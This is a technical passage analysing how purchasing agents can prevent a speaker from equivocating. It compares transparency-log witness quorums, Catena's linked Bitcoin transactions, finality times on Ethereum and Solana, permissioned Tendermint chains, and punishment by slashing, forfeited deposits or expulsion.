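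The largest group of devices has the same problem. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes ArmoredWitness, a small computer that TrustFabric designed to serve as a witness. Trusted custodians around the world keep 15 of these devices. Fifteen independent witnesses would tolerate four corrupt ones, but TrustFabric operates all of these, so Transparency.dev calls them a single "reputational unit". Distributing the devices protects against a power cut or a theft, but not against a malicious operator or a flaw in their shared design.

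ArmoredWitness also brings special hardware back into a scheme meant to replace it. Each device checks its own software from the first instruction it runs, and the public can inspect the hardware design, the software and a log of updates. A, B and D don't need such a device, and a witness can run on an ordinary server. But readers who value these witnesses for their hardware are again relying on a chip and its designers.

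Google, Geomys, IPng Networks and the parent company of the Sigsum witnesses are four separate organisations, the smallest number that tolerates one corrupt member. A reader would need cosignatures from three of them. The four are not fully independent, because IPng Networks runs witness software that TrustFabric developed, and one bug could affect both.

### Readers who trust different witnesses

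The quorum formula assumes that A and B use the same list of witnesses. If they rely on entirely separate sets, the operator can show one history to A's witnesses and another to B's, and no witness will notice anything wrong, even if all of them are honest. Niels Möller raised this case on the Sigsum mailing list, with a software user and a monitor in place of A and B.

Witness lists that partly overlap can also fail. Suppose A and B each trust 10 witnesses and require seven cosignatures, and five witnesses are on both lists. The operator gets A's seven from the five that only A trusts and two of the shared ones. It gets B's seven from the five that only B trusts and two other shared ones. No witness has signed both views, so the split succeeds even though all 15 are honest. The purchasing agents should therefore agree on one policy when they form the group.

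Valsorda gives an example in which clients and monitors use the same list of 10 witness operators but require different numbers of cosignatures. Clients accept a checkpoint with three, so that the service survives many failures. Monitors must then see at least eight. Since 3 + 8 is one more than 10, any client's set shares at least one witness with any monitor's set. This protects against a split only if that shared witness is honest. If b of the N witnesses may be corrupt, the two requirements must add up to at least N + b + 1.

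Two clients with three cosignatures each could still accept different histories. The operator could not then give a monitor eight cosignatures on either history, so the monitor would eventually raise an alarm. Detecting the split later suits a key directory but not A and B, who both act on what they read, so each of them needs the full quorum. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* has not yet settled how monitors should obtain their extra cosignatures.

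Möller also suggested making the operator commit to a checkpoint before it learns which witness is asking, so that it would not know which history to show. The current protocol does not work this way because the operator contacts each witness itself.

### What witnesses leave unchecked

An ordinary witness sees hashes but not entries, so it would sign for a log that contained a forged certificate, or an order that D did not intend to honour. Transparency.dev notes that one witness can serve almost any kind of log because it does not read the entries. Monitors must still read the entries, and the cosignatures assure them that they are reading the same history as everyone else.

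This matters most in a shared log. If D submits two orders for the same pool, every witness will sign the resulting checkpoint, because the log has only grown. So A and B must still apply the first-entry rule themselves. They don't need to do this if each speaker has a separate log.

Witnesses could do more if they could see the content. Syta and colleagues suggest, for example, having them check that each version number of a piece of software has only one program file. The purchasing agents could have them refuse any checkpoint that contains a second order from D for the same pool. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* allows such additional promises if readers know which witness makes them. But the agents would have to reveal their orders to the witnesses, the witnesses would need custom software, and fewer organisations might volunteer.

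Slow checks would also delay publication. Syta and colleagues propose two cosignatures for such cases. A witness gives the first immediately to confirm that it has seen the statement, and adds the second if it finishes its checks in time. A could sign a small contract after the first cosignature but wait for the second before signing a large contract.

### Cloudflare's auditing of WhatsApp

WhatsApp uses a single outside auditor, Cloudflare, instead of a network of witnesses. *Auditing Key Transparency* (Galicer, Meunier and Lewi) explains that Cloudflare checks that each new version of WhatsApp's key directory, called an epoch, is unique, in order and follows correctly from the last, then signs the result.

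Cloudflare therefore does more than an ordinary witness. In *A witness ecosystem*, Meunier describes its system as both a witness, which can serve many logs, and an auditor, which checks that a particular kind of log is correctly built. Neither job requires Cloudflare to see users' names, phone numbers or keys. Users' own apps have to check that the keys listed for them are right.

In the quorum formula, this arrangement has N = 1, M = 1 and b = 0. All users rely on the same auditor, so they cannot be split between separate sets of witnesses. WhatsApp cannot show two groups of users different versions of an epoch, both signed by Cloudflare, unless Cloudflare helps or someone steals its key. Galicer and colleagues therefore call the auditor a trusted third party. They report that neither the log nor the auditor had been corrupted by the time of writing, but they work for Cloudflare and WhatsApp's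 owner, Meta, so this is the operators' own account.

Failures have caused more trouble than dishonesty. WhatsApp is supposed to publish an epoch every 30 seconds. During some incidents it could not, and updates accumulated until the proofs were six times their normal size. The proofs exceeded the capacity Cloudflare had set aside, so verification slowed, and Cloudflare did not resume signing until the incident was over. With 15 witnesses and a quorum of 11, four could fail without stopping the log. A failure at WhatsApp would still stop it, because witnesses can only sign what an operator publishes.

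Galicer and colleagues give several reasons why there are not more auditors. Few people understand the technology well, existing directories use different designs, and checking a directory on WhatsApp's scale is expensive. None of these would stop three companies with a few thousand orders a year from appointing an outside firm as auditor, but A and B would then have to trust that firm as completely as they would have trusted the chip's maker.

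## What does a blockchain add as a broadcast channel, and how long is the wait?

A blockchain gives A and B one ordered list that no single company operates, so they don't have to choose a log operator or recruit witnesses. The wait is about an hour on Bitcoin with the usual precautions and about 15 minutes on Ethereum. Solana's developers say it has been about 150 milliseconds on their chain since an upgrade in October 2026.

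### An ordered list without an operator

A blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers copy and extend in batches, or blocks. On Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. The winner adds the next block and receives new coins. The puzzle's difficulty adjusts so that a block appears every ten minutes on average.

Each block has an 80-byte header, which contains the hash of the previous header and the root of a Merkle tree of the block's transactions. A reader who has the headers can use an inclusion proof to check that a transaction is on the list, as with a transparency log. When two miners solve the puzzle at about the same time, the chain forks into two branches. Miners eventually settle on the branch that took more computation, and the other branch's blocks drop out of the list. Readers therefore usually wait for six further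 blocks, called confirmations, on top of a transaction before they rely on it.

A Bitcoin transaction takes coins from the outputs of earlier transactions and assigns them to new outputs. Miners accept only one transaction that spends a given output, because otherwise a buyer could pay two sellers with the same coin. Such an attempt is called a double spend.

### Why posting a hash is not enough

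Many designs post the hash of a statement on a blockchain, which is called anchoring. Bitcoin has a type of output for this that holds a little data and that nobody can spend. An anchored hash proves that the statement existed by a certain time, but it does not prove that no other version exists.

*Catena* (Tomescu and Devadas, 2017) describes how a speaker can exploit this. Suppose D posts two transactions that spend unrelated coins. One contains the hash of "pool 7: 100 units" and the other the hash of "pool 7: 0 units". Miners include both because neither is a double spend. D shows A the first and B the second. Each agent gets a correct inclusion proof, and after about an hour each transaction has six confirmations. A and B are now acting on different numbers, even though Bitcoin has worked as designed.

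An agent that read every transaction on Bitcoin would find both hashes and could accept only the first as valid. In November 2016 this meant downloading almost 90 gigabytes, and the chain was growing by 52 gigabytes a year. Keybase, a directory of users' public keys, published its root hash on Bitcoin every six hours in transactions signed with a fixed key. A phone that cannot download the whole chain has to ask other computers to pick out Keybase's transactions. Those computers can leave some out, so the phone can't rule out a second root hash. Tomescu and Devadas found the same weakness in two schemes for timestamping data on Bitcoin.

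Anyone assessing an anchoring design can use this attack as a test. Suppose the speaker posts two versions and shows each reader only one. If all the readers' checks still succeed, the design provides a timestamp but does not prevent equivocation.

### How Catena links the statements

Catena passes this test by putting the hash of each statement in a transaction that spends an output of the previous one. D starts its log with a genesis transaction, which puts a small amount of bitcoin in an output that only D's key can spend. A and B save the ID of this transaction when they form the group. To publish its first statement, D spends the genesis output in a transaction that contains the statement's hash and returns the remaining coins to D in a new output, called the continuation output. The transaction for D's second statement spends the continuation output, and so on.

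```
genesis --> tx1 --> tx2 --> ... --> tx6 --> tx7
            h(s1)   h(s2)           h(s6)   h("100 units")
```

When D sends A its order for pool 7, A makes five checks on transaction 7:

1. It has the right format, with one data output and one continuation output.
2. An inclusion proof shows that it is in a block.
3. Its first input spends the continuation output of transaction 6.
4. D's key signed it.
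5. Enough blocks have followed. Tomescu and Devadas recommend at least six.

To convince B that it ordered nothing, D would need a second transaction 7 that passes the same checks. That transaction would have to spend the continuation output of transaction 6 again, and miners reject double spends. The unlinked transactions in the anchoring attack fail the third check.

The same reasoning covers every position in the log. A and B start from the same genesis transaction. If they agree on transaction k − 1, they also agree on transaction k, because the chain contains at most one transaction that spends the continuation output of transaction k − 1. The hash in transaction k then fixes the statement. So if A and B read the same blockchain, valid_D(k, m) and valid_D(k, m′) together imply m = m′. Each reader must check all the earlier transactions in order, which is more work than checking one inclusion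 proof in a transparency log.

D can add coins through extra inputs when the log runs out of money. Only the first input counts as the link, so D can't use the others to join two logs. Someone who steals D's key can add false statements or end the log with a badly formed transaction, but can't show A and B different logs. Tomescu and Devadas point out that Bitcoin as a witness has no secret key to steal, while each member of a witness network has one.

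Catena does not force D to tell B anything. The server that stores the log can hide transaction 7, so B's copy ends at transaction 6. B can look for the missing transaction by asking several computers with complete copies of the chain whether anyone has spent the last continuation output. The transaction contains only the hash of the order, so B still needs D or A to send the order itself before it can calculate the total.

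### Several speakers in one log

The purchasing agents could share one Catena log by letting any of them spend each continuation output. They would compete to spend it, and miners would decide whose entry came next. This gives the group a totally ordered list, in which a closing entry can end the pool. Since any member could also take the coins, Tomescu and Devadas suggest keeping the balance small and topping it up often. The members should also agree on a maximum fee, because otherwise one of them could outbid the others for every entry.

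A shared log of this kind is slow. Catena adds at most one statement per block, so three orders and a closing entry take about 40 minutes to get onto the chain. The closing entry then needs about another hour to collect six confirmations.

It is faster to collect the orders in an ordinary transparency log and have its operator put only the log's root hash in each Catena transaction. One transaction then covers any number of orders, and the operator can't show A and B different roots for the same position. Tomescu and Devadas added 155 lines of code to CONIKS, the early key directory, to make it work this way. They had to make it publish new versions every ten minutes instead of every minute. The CONIKS test client was incomplete, so their demonstration showed that the two systems can be combined but did not yet protect any users.

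### What Catena cost in 2016, and what it would cost now

A Catena reader needs all of Bitcoin's block headers, which came to about 35 megabytes in November 2016, compared with 90 gigabytes for the whole chain. Each statement adds about 600 bytes, with 235 for the transaction and up to 350 for the inclusion proof. At 80 bytes every ten minutes, the headers grow by about 4.2 megabytes a year, so they should total about 77 megabytes by late 2026, which an ordinary phone can still handle easily.

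The fee is harder to predict. Tomescu and Devadas calculated 70 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) per byte, or 16,450 satoshis for a statement, which was 12 US cents with bitcoin at $706.54. Keybase was paying about 7 cents. A fee of 16,450 satoshis would be $16.45 if a bitcoin were worth $100,000. The rate per byte also changes with demand for space in the blocks. At one satoshi per byte, with bitcoin still at $100,000, the fee would be 24 cents.

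Demand can push fees up quickly. *b_verify* (Aspegren, 2018) reports that the average fee for a place in the next block was almost $40 in January 2018 and had fallen to several dollars by August. Companies that buy parts in bulk could afford either fee, but both would rule out a separate transaction for every small purchase.

### Many logs in one transaction

Aspegren designed b_verify to spread the cost of each Bitcoin transaction over many speakers. He estimates that a thousand applications, each with its own Catena log, would use almost half of Bitcoin's capacity. His main example is warehouse receipts, which entitle the holder to stored goods and can serve as security for loans. A warehouse in China fraudulently obtained several loans against the same goods because it could show different records to different parties.

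In b_verify, one server keeps the latest signed statement from every speaker in a Merkle tree. The hash of a speaker's public key determines its place in the tree, so D has exactly one place. The server publishes the root of each new version of the tree through a Catena log. One Bitcoin transaction can commit 100,000 new statements, which reduced the cost at 2018 prices to thousandths of a cent per statement. Aspegren's prototype handled a million logs and processed 1,112 new statements a second.

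D needs a proof for every root, including those published when it had nothing new to say, because it could hide a second statement under any root it skipped. Suppose root 20 covers D's order for 100 units and root 21 follows an hour later. To show A that it has not replaced the order, D also has to provide the hashes that connect its unchanged statement to root 21. Most of the hashes stay the same from one version to the next, so each speaker has to download only kilobytes a day.

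The server can't forge D's statements because it lacks D's key, and Catena prevents it from publishing two different roots for one position. The server can still ignore a new statement, or present an old one as new by putting it back in the tree. D can prevent replays by numbering its statements. Recovery is harder if the server publishes a root and then disappears without supplying the proofs. The speakers could pool their logs to rebuild the tree, but a single speaker could prevent this by refusing to take part.

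Batching does not shorten the wait. A statement in b_verify counts only after Bitcoin has confirmed the root that covers it.

### Why six confirmations

The chance that a Bitcoin transaction will disappear from the chain falls with each further block but never reaches zero. Suppose an attacker with a fraction q of all mining power is secretly building a branch without D's order, and each new block is the attacker's with probability q. Let P be the probability that the attacker ever makes up a deficit of one block. It either finds the next block or falls a further block behind, in which case it has two blocks to make up:

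P = q + (1 − q)P².

When q is less than one half, the relevant solution is P = q/(1 − q). The chance of ever making up z blocks is then (q/(1 − q))ᶻ. For six blocks, this is about two in a million if the attacker has 10 per cent of the mining power, 0.6 per cent if it has 30 per cent, and 30 per cent if it has 45 per cent. An attacker with half the mining power always catches up eventually.

The real risk is higher than these figures, because the attacker can also mine during the hour it takes for the six confirmations to appear, and may be only two or three blocks behind by the end. A reader who worries about a powerful attacker can wait for more blocks.

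Tomescu and Devadas put the wait for six confirmations at 60 minutes or more. Blocks arrive irregularly. If they arrive at random, ten minutes apart on average, six blocks take longer than 90 minutes about 12 per cent of the time. A purchasing pool that relies on Bitcoin should therefore close at least two hours before the supplier's offer expires. Readers can also act at once and check the chain later, but A and B would then again detect the lie only after acting on it.

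### Finality on Ethereum

Ethereum has replaced miners with validators, which are computers whose owners have locked up some of the chain's currency as a deposit, or stake. Each validator's vote counts in proportion to its stake, a system called proof of stake. Because the chain has a list of its validators, they can vote to make a block final, after which readers treat it as irreversible. Bitcoin has no such list or vote, so its readers can only count the blocks added after a given block.

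Edgington, who coordinates Ethereum's work on faster finality, explains how long this takes. Each 12-second slot has room for one block, and a voting round lasts 32 slots. Validators with at least two-thirds of the stake must approve a block in two successive rounds, so the minimum is 2 × 32 × 12 = 768 seconds, or just under 13 minutes. On average, a transaction also waits half a round before voting starts, which brings the total to 960 seconds, or 16 minutes. The rounds are long partly because of the number of votes, since two-thirds of the stake represents well over 600,000 validators.

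Two conflicting blocks can both become final only if validators with at least a third of the stake vote for both, by the same overlap argument as for witnesses. A final block is therefore safe from replacement while attackers hold less than a third of the stake. Attackers with a third or more could finalize a conflicting block, but they would lose their deposits.

Ethereum also has a new rule for provisional confirmation, which takes about 13 seconds. It assumes that messages arrive on time and that no attacker is too powerful. When the network is in trouble, readers have to wait for finality instead. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, offers a similar choice for transfers between chains. Its standard service waits about 15 minutes for finality, while its fast service waits about 20 seconds but limits the total amount at risk. A could likewise wait for finality only before large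 contracts.

Edgington aims to reduce the time to finality to about 10 seconds in several steps, the first perhaps in 2027. One option, finalising blocks after a single round of voting, would almost halve the wait but lower the share of hostile stake the chain can tolerate from a third to about 17 or 20 per cent.

### Finality on Solana

Solana, another proof-of-stake chain, has already made this trade. According to Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026), the chain switched to a new agreement protocol on 21 October 2026 to cut the time to finality from 12.8 seconds to about 150 milliseconds. The protocol tolerates malicious validators with up to 20 per cent of the stake while another 20 per cent is offline.

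Crypto Valley Journal's *Solana Alpenglow upgrade to cut finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026) describes two routes to finality. A block that gets votes from 80 per cent of the stake in the first round is final after about 100 milliseconds. If it gets between 60 and 80 per cent, a second round follows, and finality takes about 150 milliseconds in total.

These thresholds explain the 20 per cent limit. Suppose 80 per cent of the stake votes for one block, and malicious validators hold just under 20 per cent. Then more than 60 per cent of the stake is honest and has voted for that block. That leaves less than 40 per cent that could vote for a rival, which is too little for either route. On the slower route, any two groups with 60 per cent of the stake share at least 20 per cent, so at least one honest validator must be in both.

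The 150-millisecond finality time is still the developers' claim. The Block's *Anza's Alpenglow goes live on Solana, cutting finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026) attributes it to Anza, the company that built the protocol. Just before the switch, Crypto Valley Journal noted that Solana itself described the time as an expectation, and that good results on test networks did not prove it would hold under real load. Even if finality took ten times longer, the wait would be about as short as for a cosigned log.

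| Method | Approximate wait | What could make A and B accept different orders |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, six confirmations | 60 minutes | An attacker outpaces the other miners, or the network splits |
| Ethereum, provisional confirmation | 13 seconds | Late messages or a powerful attacker |
| Ethereum, finality | 13 to 16 minutes | Validators with a third of the stake vote both ways |
| Solana, finality | 0.15 seconds (target) | Validators with a fifth of the stake collude |

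### When the network splits

Bitcoin needs a known limit on message delays as well as an honest majority of mining power. *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) proves that without such a limit, no protocol can reliably reach agreement if participants can come and go without notice, even if all of them are honest.

The difficulty resembles A's problem of not knowing whether B has crashed or is only slow. Suppose half of Bitcoin's miners go silent. If they have left for good, the others must continue without them, or the chain will stop. But if a broken cable has separated the two halves, both will continue, and there will be two chains. If A is on one side and B on the other, each could see six confirmations for a different order from D. With half the usual mining power, six blocks would take about two hours instead of one, so an agent that compared the rate of new blocks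 with its own clock might notice the problem.

A vote that needs two-thirds of a known stake cannot succeed on both sides of such a split. If neither side has two-thirds, finality stops until the connection returns. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden show that a proof-of-stake protocol of this kind can work without a known limit on delays, provided less than a third of the stake is faulty and honest validators stay online. Ethereum keeps adding blocks while finality is stalled, so a reader who accepts blocks before they are final takes a risk similar to the one on Bitcoin.

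### Readers who are cut off

An attacker who controls A's connections can hide Bitcoin's real blocks and show A a false branch, but must mine that branch itself. With 10 per cent of all mining power, the attacker needs about 100 minutes per block, or nearly 12 hours to mine the block containing a false order and the six blocks that confirm it. With less power, the attack could take days or weeks. A should therefore stop accepting statements when new blocks arrive much more slowly than normal.

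A more powerful attacker needs to isolate A only briefly. It secretly mines a six-block branch that is one block ahead of the public chain, then shows it only to A. Once A has accepted the order, the attacker abandons the branch, and the public chain confirms a different order. A computer with a complete copy of the chain would pass the branch on to others, who might defeat the attack by adopting it. A reader with only headers can't do this. Tomescu and Devadas suggest accepting a header only after several independent sources have supplied it. They exclude attackers with this much mining power from their guarantees, and note that nobody had observed one in practice.

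On a proof-of-stake chain, an attacker can't make A accept a false final block without the validators' signatures, if A knows who the current validators are. Knowing this is harder for an agent that has been offline for a long time. Validators from years ago may have withdrawn their deposits but kept their keys, and could use them to sign a different history starting from when they were validators. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that proof-of-stake protocols are vulnerable to these long-range attacks if they use only ordinary cryptographic tools. An agent that starts afresh for each purchase therefore needs a recent, trusted starting point from its owner.

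### When the software is wrong

Bitcoin had three major accidental forks in its first seven years, and each removed transactions from the chain that readers had considered confirmed. Bugs in Bitcoin's main software caused the forks of August 2010 and March 2013. During the March 2013 fork, a user double-spent against an exchange and then returned the money.

Miners caused the third fork, in July 2015. To save time, some had started building on new blocks before checking their contents. They kept extending a block that turned out to be invalid and lost more than $50,000 in rewards. Readers who relied only on headers were exposed, because they trust miners to check the blocks. Catena's software limits the damage from forks by storing the last 100 statements. If D's order drops out of the chain and a different order later replaces it, A will notice, and the two signed transactions prove that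 D equivocated.

Solana's faults have more often stopped the chain. CoinTurk's *Solana ağı 1000 gündür kesinti yaşamadan çalışmayı sürdürdü* lists several halts, including one of about 17 hours in September 2021, when automated traffic overwhelmed the validators. In September 2022, a bug in the agreement software caused a fork and stopped the chain for more than six hours. A halt does not make A and B accept different orders, but it could easily outlast the supplier's deadline.

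EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (2026) says Solana has had no reported major outage since February 2024. In August 2026 a fault at a large infrastructure provider knocked offline validators holding 29 per cent of the stake, but the chain kept producing blocks, according to CoinTurk. Under the new protocol, the remaining 71 per cent would be enough for the slower route to finality but not the faster one.

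That protocol has a short track record. CoinGape's *Solana's Alpenglow Goes Live, Aiming for 40x Faster Finality* (2026) reports that the protocol's developers wiped and restarted the test network six times, and that one attempt to switch the whole test network to the protocol failed. Crypto Valley Journal adds that two alternative versions of the validator software could not take part in the switch, so their operators had to move temporarily to software with a common origin. Until they can return to the alternatives, one bug could affect every validator at once.

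The number of independent validators also matters. Researchers at the investment company Fidelity, cited by EconoTimes, found that about 20 validator identities held more than a third of Solana's active stake in the third quarter of 2026. The largest dozen must therefore have held more than a fifth, above the new protocol's limit for malicious stake. They would risk a great deal by colluding, but A and B are relying on far fewer organisations than the size of the network suggests.

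### A chain run by the buyers

The companies that own the agents could run their own small permissioned chain, in which only a fixed list of known members votes. It needs no miners, currency or fees. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026) surveys work on Tendermint, a protocol that suits this arrangement. Its current software, CometBFT, keeps the agreement process separate from the application, so the buyers could add their own rules for orders.

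Tendermint requires more than two-thirds of the votes, so the three buyers again need a fourth member to tolerate one dishonest member. The supplier is an obvious candidate, and with four members, three votes are enough.

Members take turns proposing a block, in a fixed order. The others check the proposal and send a first vote for it. A member that sees three first votes for the block sends a second vote, and a member that sees three second votes accepts the block as final. All members forward the votes they receive.

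Suppose D, on its turn, proposes a block with "100 units" to A and a block with "0 units" to B and the supplier. If D votes for neither, the first block has one vote and the second has two. The timers run out, nobody accepts either block, and the next member makes a proposal. If D votes for the second block, that block has three votes, A learns of them from the others, and all three honest members can accept "0 units". D can therefore delay the group but can't make A and B accept different blocks.

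Members must also avoid accepting conflicting blocks in different attempts. A member that has sent a second vote for a block therefore votes only for that block from then on, unless it sees three first votes for another block from the same attempt or a later one. These rules keep the members consistent however late messages arrive. The timers affect only progress, which requires messages to eventually start arriving within some time limit.

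Each block takes three steps, so if messages between the companies take 100 milliseconds, an order can be final in about a third of a second. CometBFT then pauses briefly to collect late votes before starting the next block. This is as fast as a log with witnesses, and the blockchain has some advantages. If a proposal fails, the members move on to the next, whereas a log operator that splits its witnesses can halt its log permanently. No single operator can keep an order out, because an honest member can include it when its turn comes. The members can also reject any block that contains a second order from D for the same pool.

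However, unlike people who only read a public chain, the group depends on how many of its members are honest. If the supplier colludes with D, the two can vote with A for one block and with B for another, and both blocks will have three votes. The group could limit the danger by putting a hash of its chain in a Catena log every hour. A and B could then discover the split within a few hours, but not before they had acted on it.

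## Does punishment after the fact deter equivocation?

Punishment can deter D from equivocating if A and B are likely to catch it and D would lose more than it gains. Punishing D does not restore A's bulk price. Relying on punishment is faster, though, because D can announce an order without waiting for witnesses or a blockchain, and A and B can later compare what they heard.

### What counts as proof

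Two different orders that D signed for slot 7 prove that D equivocated. Anyone with D's public key can check both signatures, so the proof holds even if the accuser is dishonest. *Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol* (2019) describes an early design in which any validator could submit two conflicting votes as evidence, even on a branch of the chain that contained neither vote. A successful accuser received 4 per cent of the offender's deposit.

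The slot number has to be part of what D signs. Otherwise D could claim that "100 units" and "0 units" were orders for different pools. The proof shows that D's key signed both orders, but not that anyone meant to equivocate. If a thief used D's key, or D's owner restored an old backup and signed slot 7 again, the evidence would look the same.

Some agreement protocols guarantee such evidence whenever honest participants accept conflicting results. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) calls this property accountable safety. It requires a cryptographic proof that identifies at least a set number of the culprits and implicates no honest participant.

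A withheld message leaves no such proof. If D sends its order to A and nothing to B, B cannot prove that the message never came, and a rule that punished D on B's word would let B frame D. A blockchain can record that a vote is missing from a public list, but not why. Ethereum therefore has a separate penalty for being offline. *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021) distinguishes this penalty from the punishment for conflicting signatures because absence is unlikely to be malicious.

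### A deposit that equivocation unlocks

It is hard to punish a speaker who uses a pseudonym and has no reputation to lose. *Liar, Liar, Coins on Fire!* (Ruffing, Kate and Schröder, 2015) addresses this by having the speaker lock up bitcoin with a key that is revealed if the speaker equivocates.

Suppose D makes a deposit and names the supplier as beneficiary. Until an agreed expiry date, spending the deposit requires signatures from both D and the supplier. After that date and a safety margin of about four hours, D can withdraw it alone. A and B wait once for Bitcoin to confirm the deposit, then accept D's statements immediately until it expires.

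With each statement D sends an assertion, which readers check much as they would a signature. D has the same kind of key pair as a CoSi witness, with a secret number α and a public key X = g^α. For each slot, D is committed in advance to a value V. To assert a statement whose hash is x, D must supply a number r that satisfies

g^x · X^r = V.

Since X = g^α, the left side equals g^{x + αr}. D must therefore choose r so that x + αr equals the total already fixed for that slot, and it can do this because it knows α.

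As an example with small numbers, suppose α is 5 and the total for slot 7 is 17. If "100 units" hashes to 2, D sends A r = 3, because 2 + 5 × 3 = 17. If "0 units" hashes to 7, D has to send B r = 2, because 7 + 5 × 2 = 17. Anyone who has both assertions can solve 2 + 3α = 7 + 2α to get α = 5. One assertion does not reveal the key α, because readers know g^17 but not 17 itself. The real numbers are 256 bits long, so nobody can find α by trying every possibility.

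D cannot publish a separate V for every slot it might use, so it treats the slots as the 2⁶⁴ leaves of a tree and publishes only the root. The tree is too large to build, so D computes only the path from the current slot to the root, using α at each level to make the path fit the published root. If D gives B a different V for slot 7 to avoid revealing α, both paths must still end at the same root. At some level, two different inputs therefore produce the same value, which reveals α in the same way.

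On a laptop processor, D needed about 9 milliseconds to make an assertion, and a reader needed about 4 milliseconds to check it. Each assertion takes 4,160 bytes, so 10,000 of them fill about 42 megabytes. Together, the two steps take about 13 milliseconds, which is about 800 times as long as a protected message took with the SGX counter but much shorter than the wait for cosignatures or finality.

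A and B have to send every assertion to the supplier, who compares them, extracts the key if two conflict, and claims the deposit. The scheme fails if the supplier colludes with D, since the supplier could claim the deposit and return the money to D. D can instead make a deposit with no named beneficiary. Once that deposit expires, anyone who knows the key can try to spend the money, and the miner of the next block will probably take it.

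D might then mine the block itself. Ruffing and colleagues calculate that a speaker with a fraction m of all mining power recovers its deposit with probability m/(1 − m). With a quarter of the power, D would recover it one time in three, so the deposit must be one and a half times the intended penalty. On chains whose scripts can check evidence directly, two ordinary signatures are enough to release the money, so the special assertions are unnecessary.

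Ruffing and colleagues give an example where punishment works well. A passenger pays on buses that are offline during the day, and could spend the same money on two of them. The bus company can detect this when it compares its records at night. By then it has lost only a few fares, so a deposit from the passenger worth at least a day ticket covers the loss.

### Forfeited stake on Ethereum

Ethereum confiscates part of a validator's stake, a penalty called slashing, if the validator signs two blocks for the same slot or casts conflicting votes. The penalty grows with the total stake slashed in the same period. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, this punishes an isolated fault lightly but a mass violation, which might be an attempt to finalise conflicting blocks, as severely as possible.

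Slashing is rare. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 cases between the launch in December 2020 and 15 May 2023, 230 involving votes and 18 involving blocks. In 81 per cent of cases, the slashing came within ten slots (two minutes) of the offence. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* gives a total of 414 by February 2024, about one in 2,800 of the validators that had ever made a deposit. More recent figures from Rated, a site that tracks validators, add up to 573.

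As far as Consensys knew, operational errors caused all 414 cases. Two companies, Kraken and Bitcoin Suisse, account for 207 of the 573 in Rated's figures. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) reports that 39 validators lost stake on 10 September 2025 because their operator, Ankr, ran the same keys in two places during maintenance and both copies voted. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* put one validator's loss that day at 0.3 ether, then worth about $1,300. The owner of an AI agent could make the same mistake by starting a second copy before stopping the first.

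Few slashable acts on Ethereum seem to go unpunished. Data from a popular website that displays Ethereum's records suggested that more than three-quarters had gone unpunished, but *Don't Trust, Verify* traced every apparent case to the website's recording errors.

These figures show that Ethereum catches careless operators quickly. They provide little evidence about deterrence, because nobody can count the attacks that validators considered and abandoned, and some validators would have behaved honestly without a penalty.

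Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, argue that a large stake does not guarantee deterrence. A penalty takes effect only when validators include it in a final block, so a coalition that controls the chain can block its own punishment. The argument requires a coalition with more power than it would need to split the chain, and it ignores any fall in the currency's value that might follow an attack. It also doesn't apply to courts or other enforcement outside the chain. The purchasing agents should therefore not keep their deposits on a chain they run themselves, because D might then help decide whether it loses its own deposit.

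Some chains have relied on enforcement outside the protocol from the start. Helius, a Solana services company, explains that Solana's users could agree to restart the network and confiscate an offender's stake. When Helius wrote this, Solana had never slashed a validator.

### Expelling proven liars

A group can also use the proof to expel the liar. *ZLB* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2024) presents the Zero-Loss Blockchain, described there as the first blockchain to tolerate an attacker that controls more than half of the members. It lets honest members disagree for a while, then removes the members who caused the disagreement and merges the conflicting blocks.

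With n members, the system can recover if fewer than 5n/9 are faulty. In a group of 90, at least 30 members must sign conflicting messages to make honest members accept different blocks. The honest members exchange the messages they received, assemble proofs against those 30, and ignore those members from then on. The remaining 60 members can reach agreement if fewer than 20 of them are faulty, so the group can start with up to 49 faulty members.

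This claim holds only if fewer than a third of the members behave arbitrarily, which includes refusing to take part. Any other faulty members may only try to cause disagreement and must otherwise follow the protocol, because a majority that went silent would stop the chain and leave no proof. To be certain that no conflicting block exists, a member must receive matching messages from at least eight-ninths of the group, or 80 of the 90. Until then, it may be acting on a block that others do not have.

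Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli tested the system on up to 90 machines across two continents. With no faulty members, it processed 16,626 transactions a second, 5.6 times as many as HotStuff, a well-known agreement protocol. They attribute the difference to their system combining batches from many members, while HotStuff accepts one member's batch at a time.

The experiments also included attacks in which just under five-ninths of the members lied. When the liars cast conflicting votes and messages took realistic times to arrive, they could barely cause a single disagreement. Delaying messages between groups of honest members by ten seconds let the same attack produce up to 52 conflicting proposals in a system of 100 members. When delays were long, the members took 57 seconds to agree on whom to expel and another 21 seconds to admit replacements.

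Expulsion would help the purchasing agents if they ran a chain with the supplier and the supplier colluded with D. Two liars among four members is just within the limit, provided that at most one of them also stops taking part. A and B would get proof against both and could expel them. But that would leave a group of two, which tolerates no liars, and A would still have its contract.

The Zero-Loss Blockchain replaces expelled members from a pool of candidates. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli assume that enough of the candidates are honest and that no former member becomes a candidate again. Without these assumptions, equivocators could return under new names as fast as the group expelled them.

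### Removing a log from browsers' lists

Browser makers can punish the operator of a certificate log without taking any money. If two signed checkpoints prove that the log showed a split view, browser makers can remove it from their lists of trusted logs. Certificate authorities then have no reason to submit certificates to the log, because browsers will not accept its promises to log them.

The sanction is strong because a few browser makers control access to almost all users and decide which new logs to admit, so an operator cannot start another log and expect browsers to trust it. But removal also affects authorities and websites that relied on the log honestly, which may make browser makers reluctant to act on weak evidence. The supplier could impose a similar sanction on a smaller scale by refusing bulk orders from any pool that includes D.

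### When does equivocation stop paying?

Suppose D gains G by equivocating, has a deposit S, and loses the deposit with probability q. If D keeps its gain even when A and B catch it, its expected profit is

G − qS.

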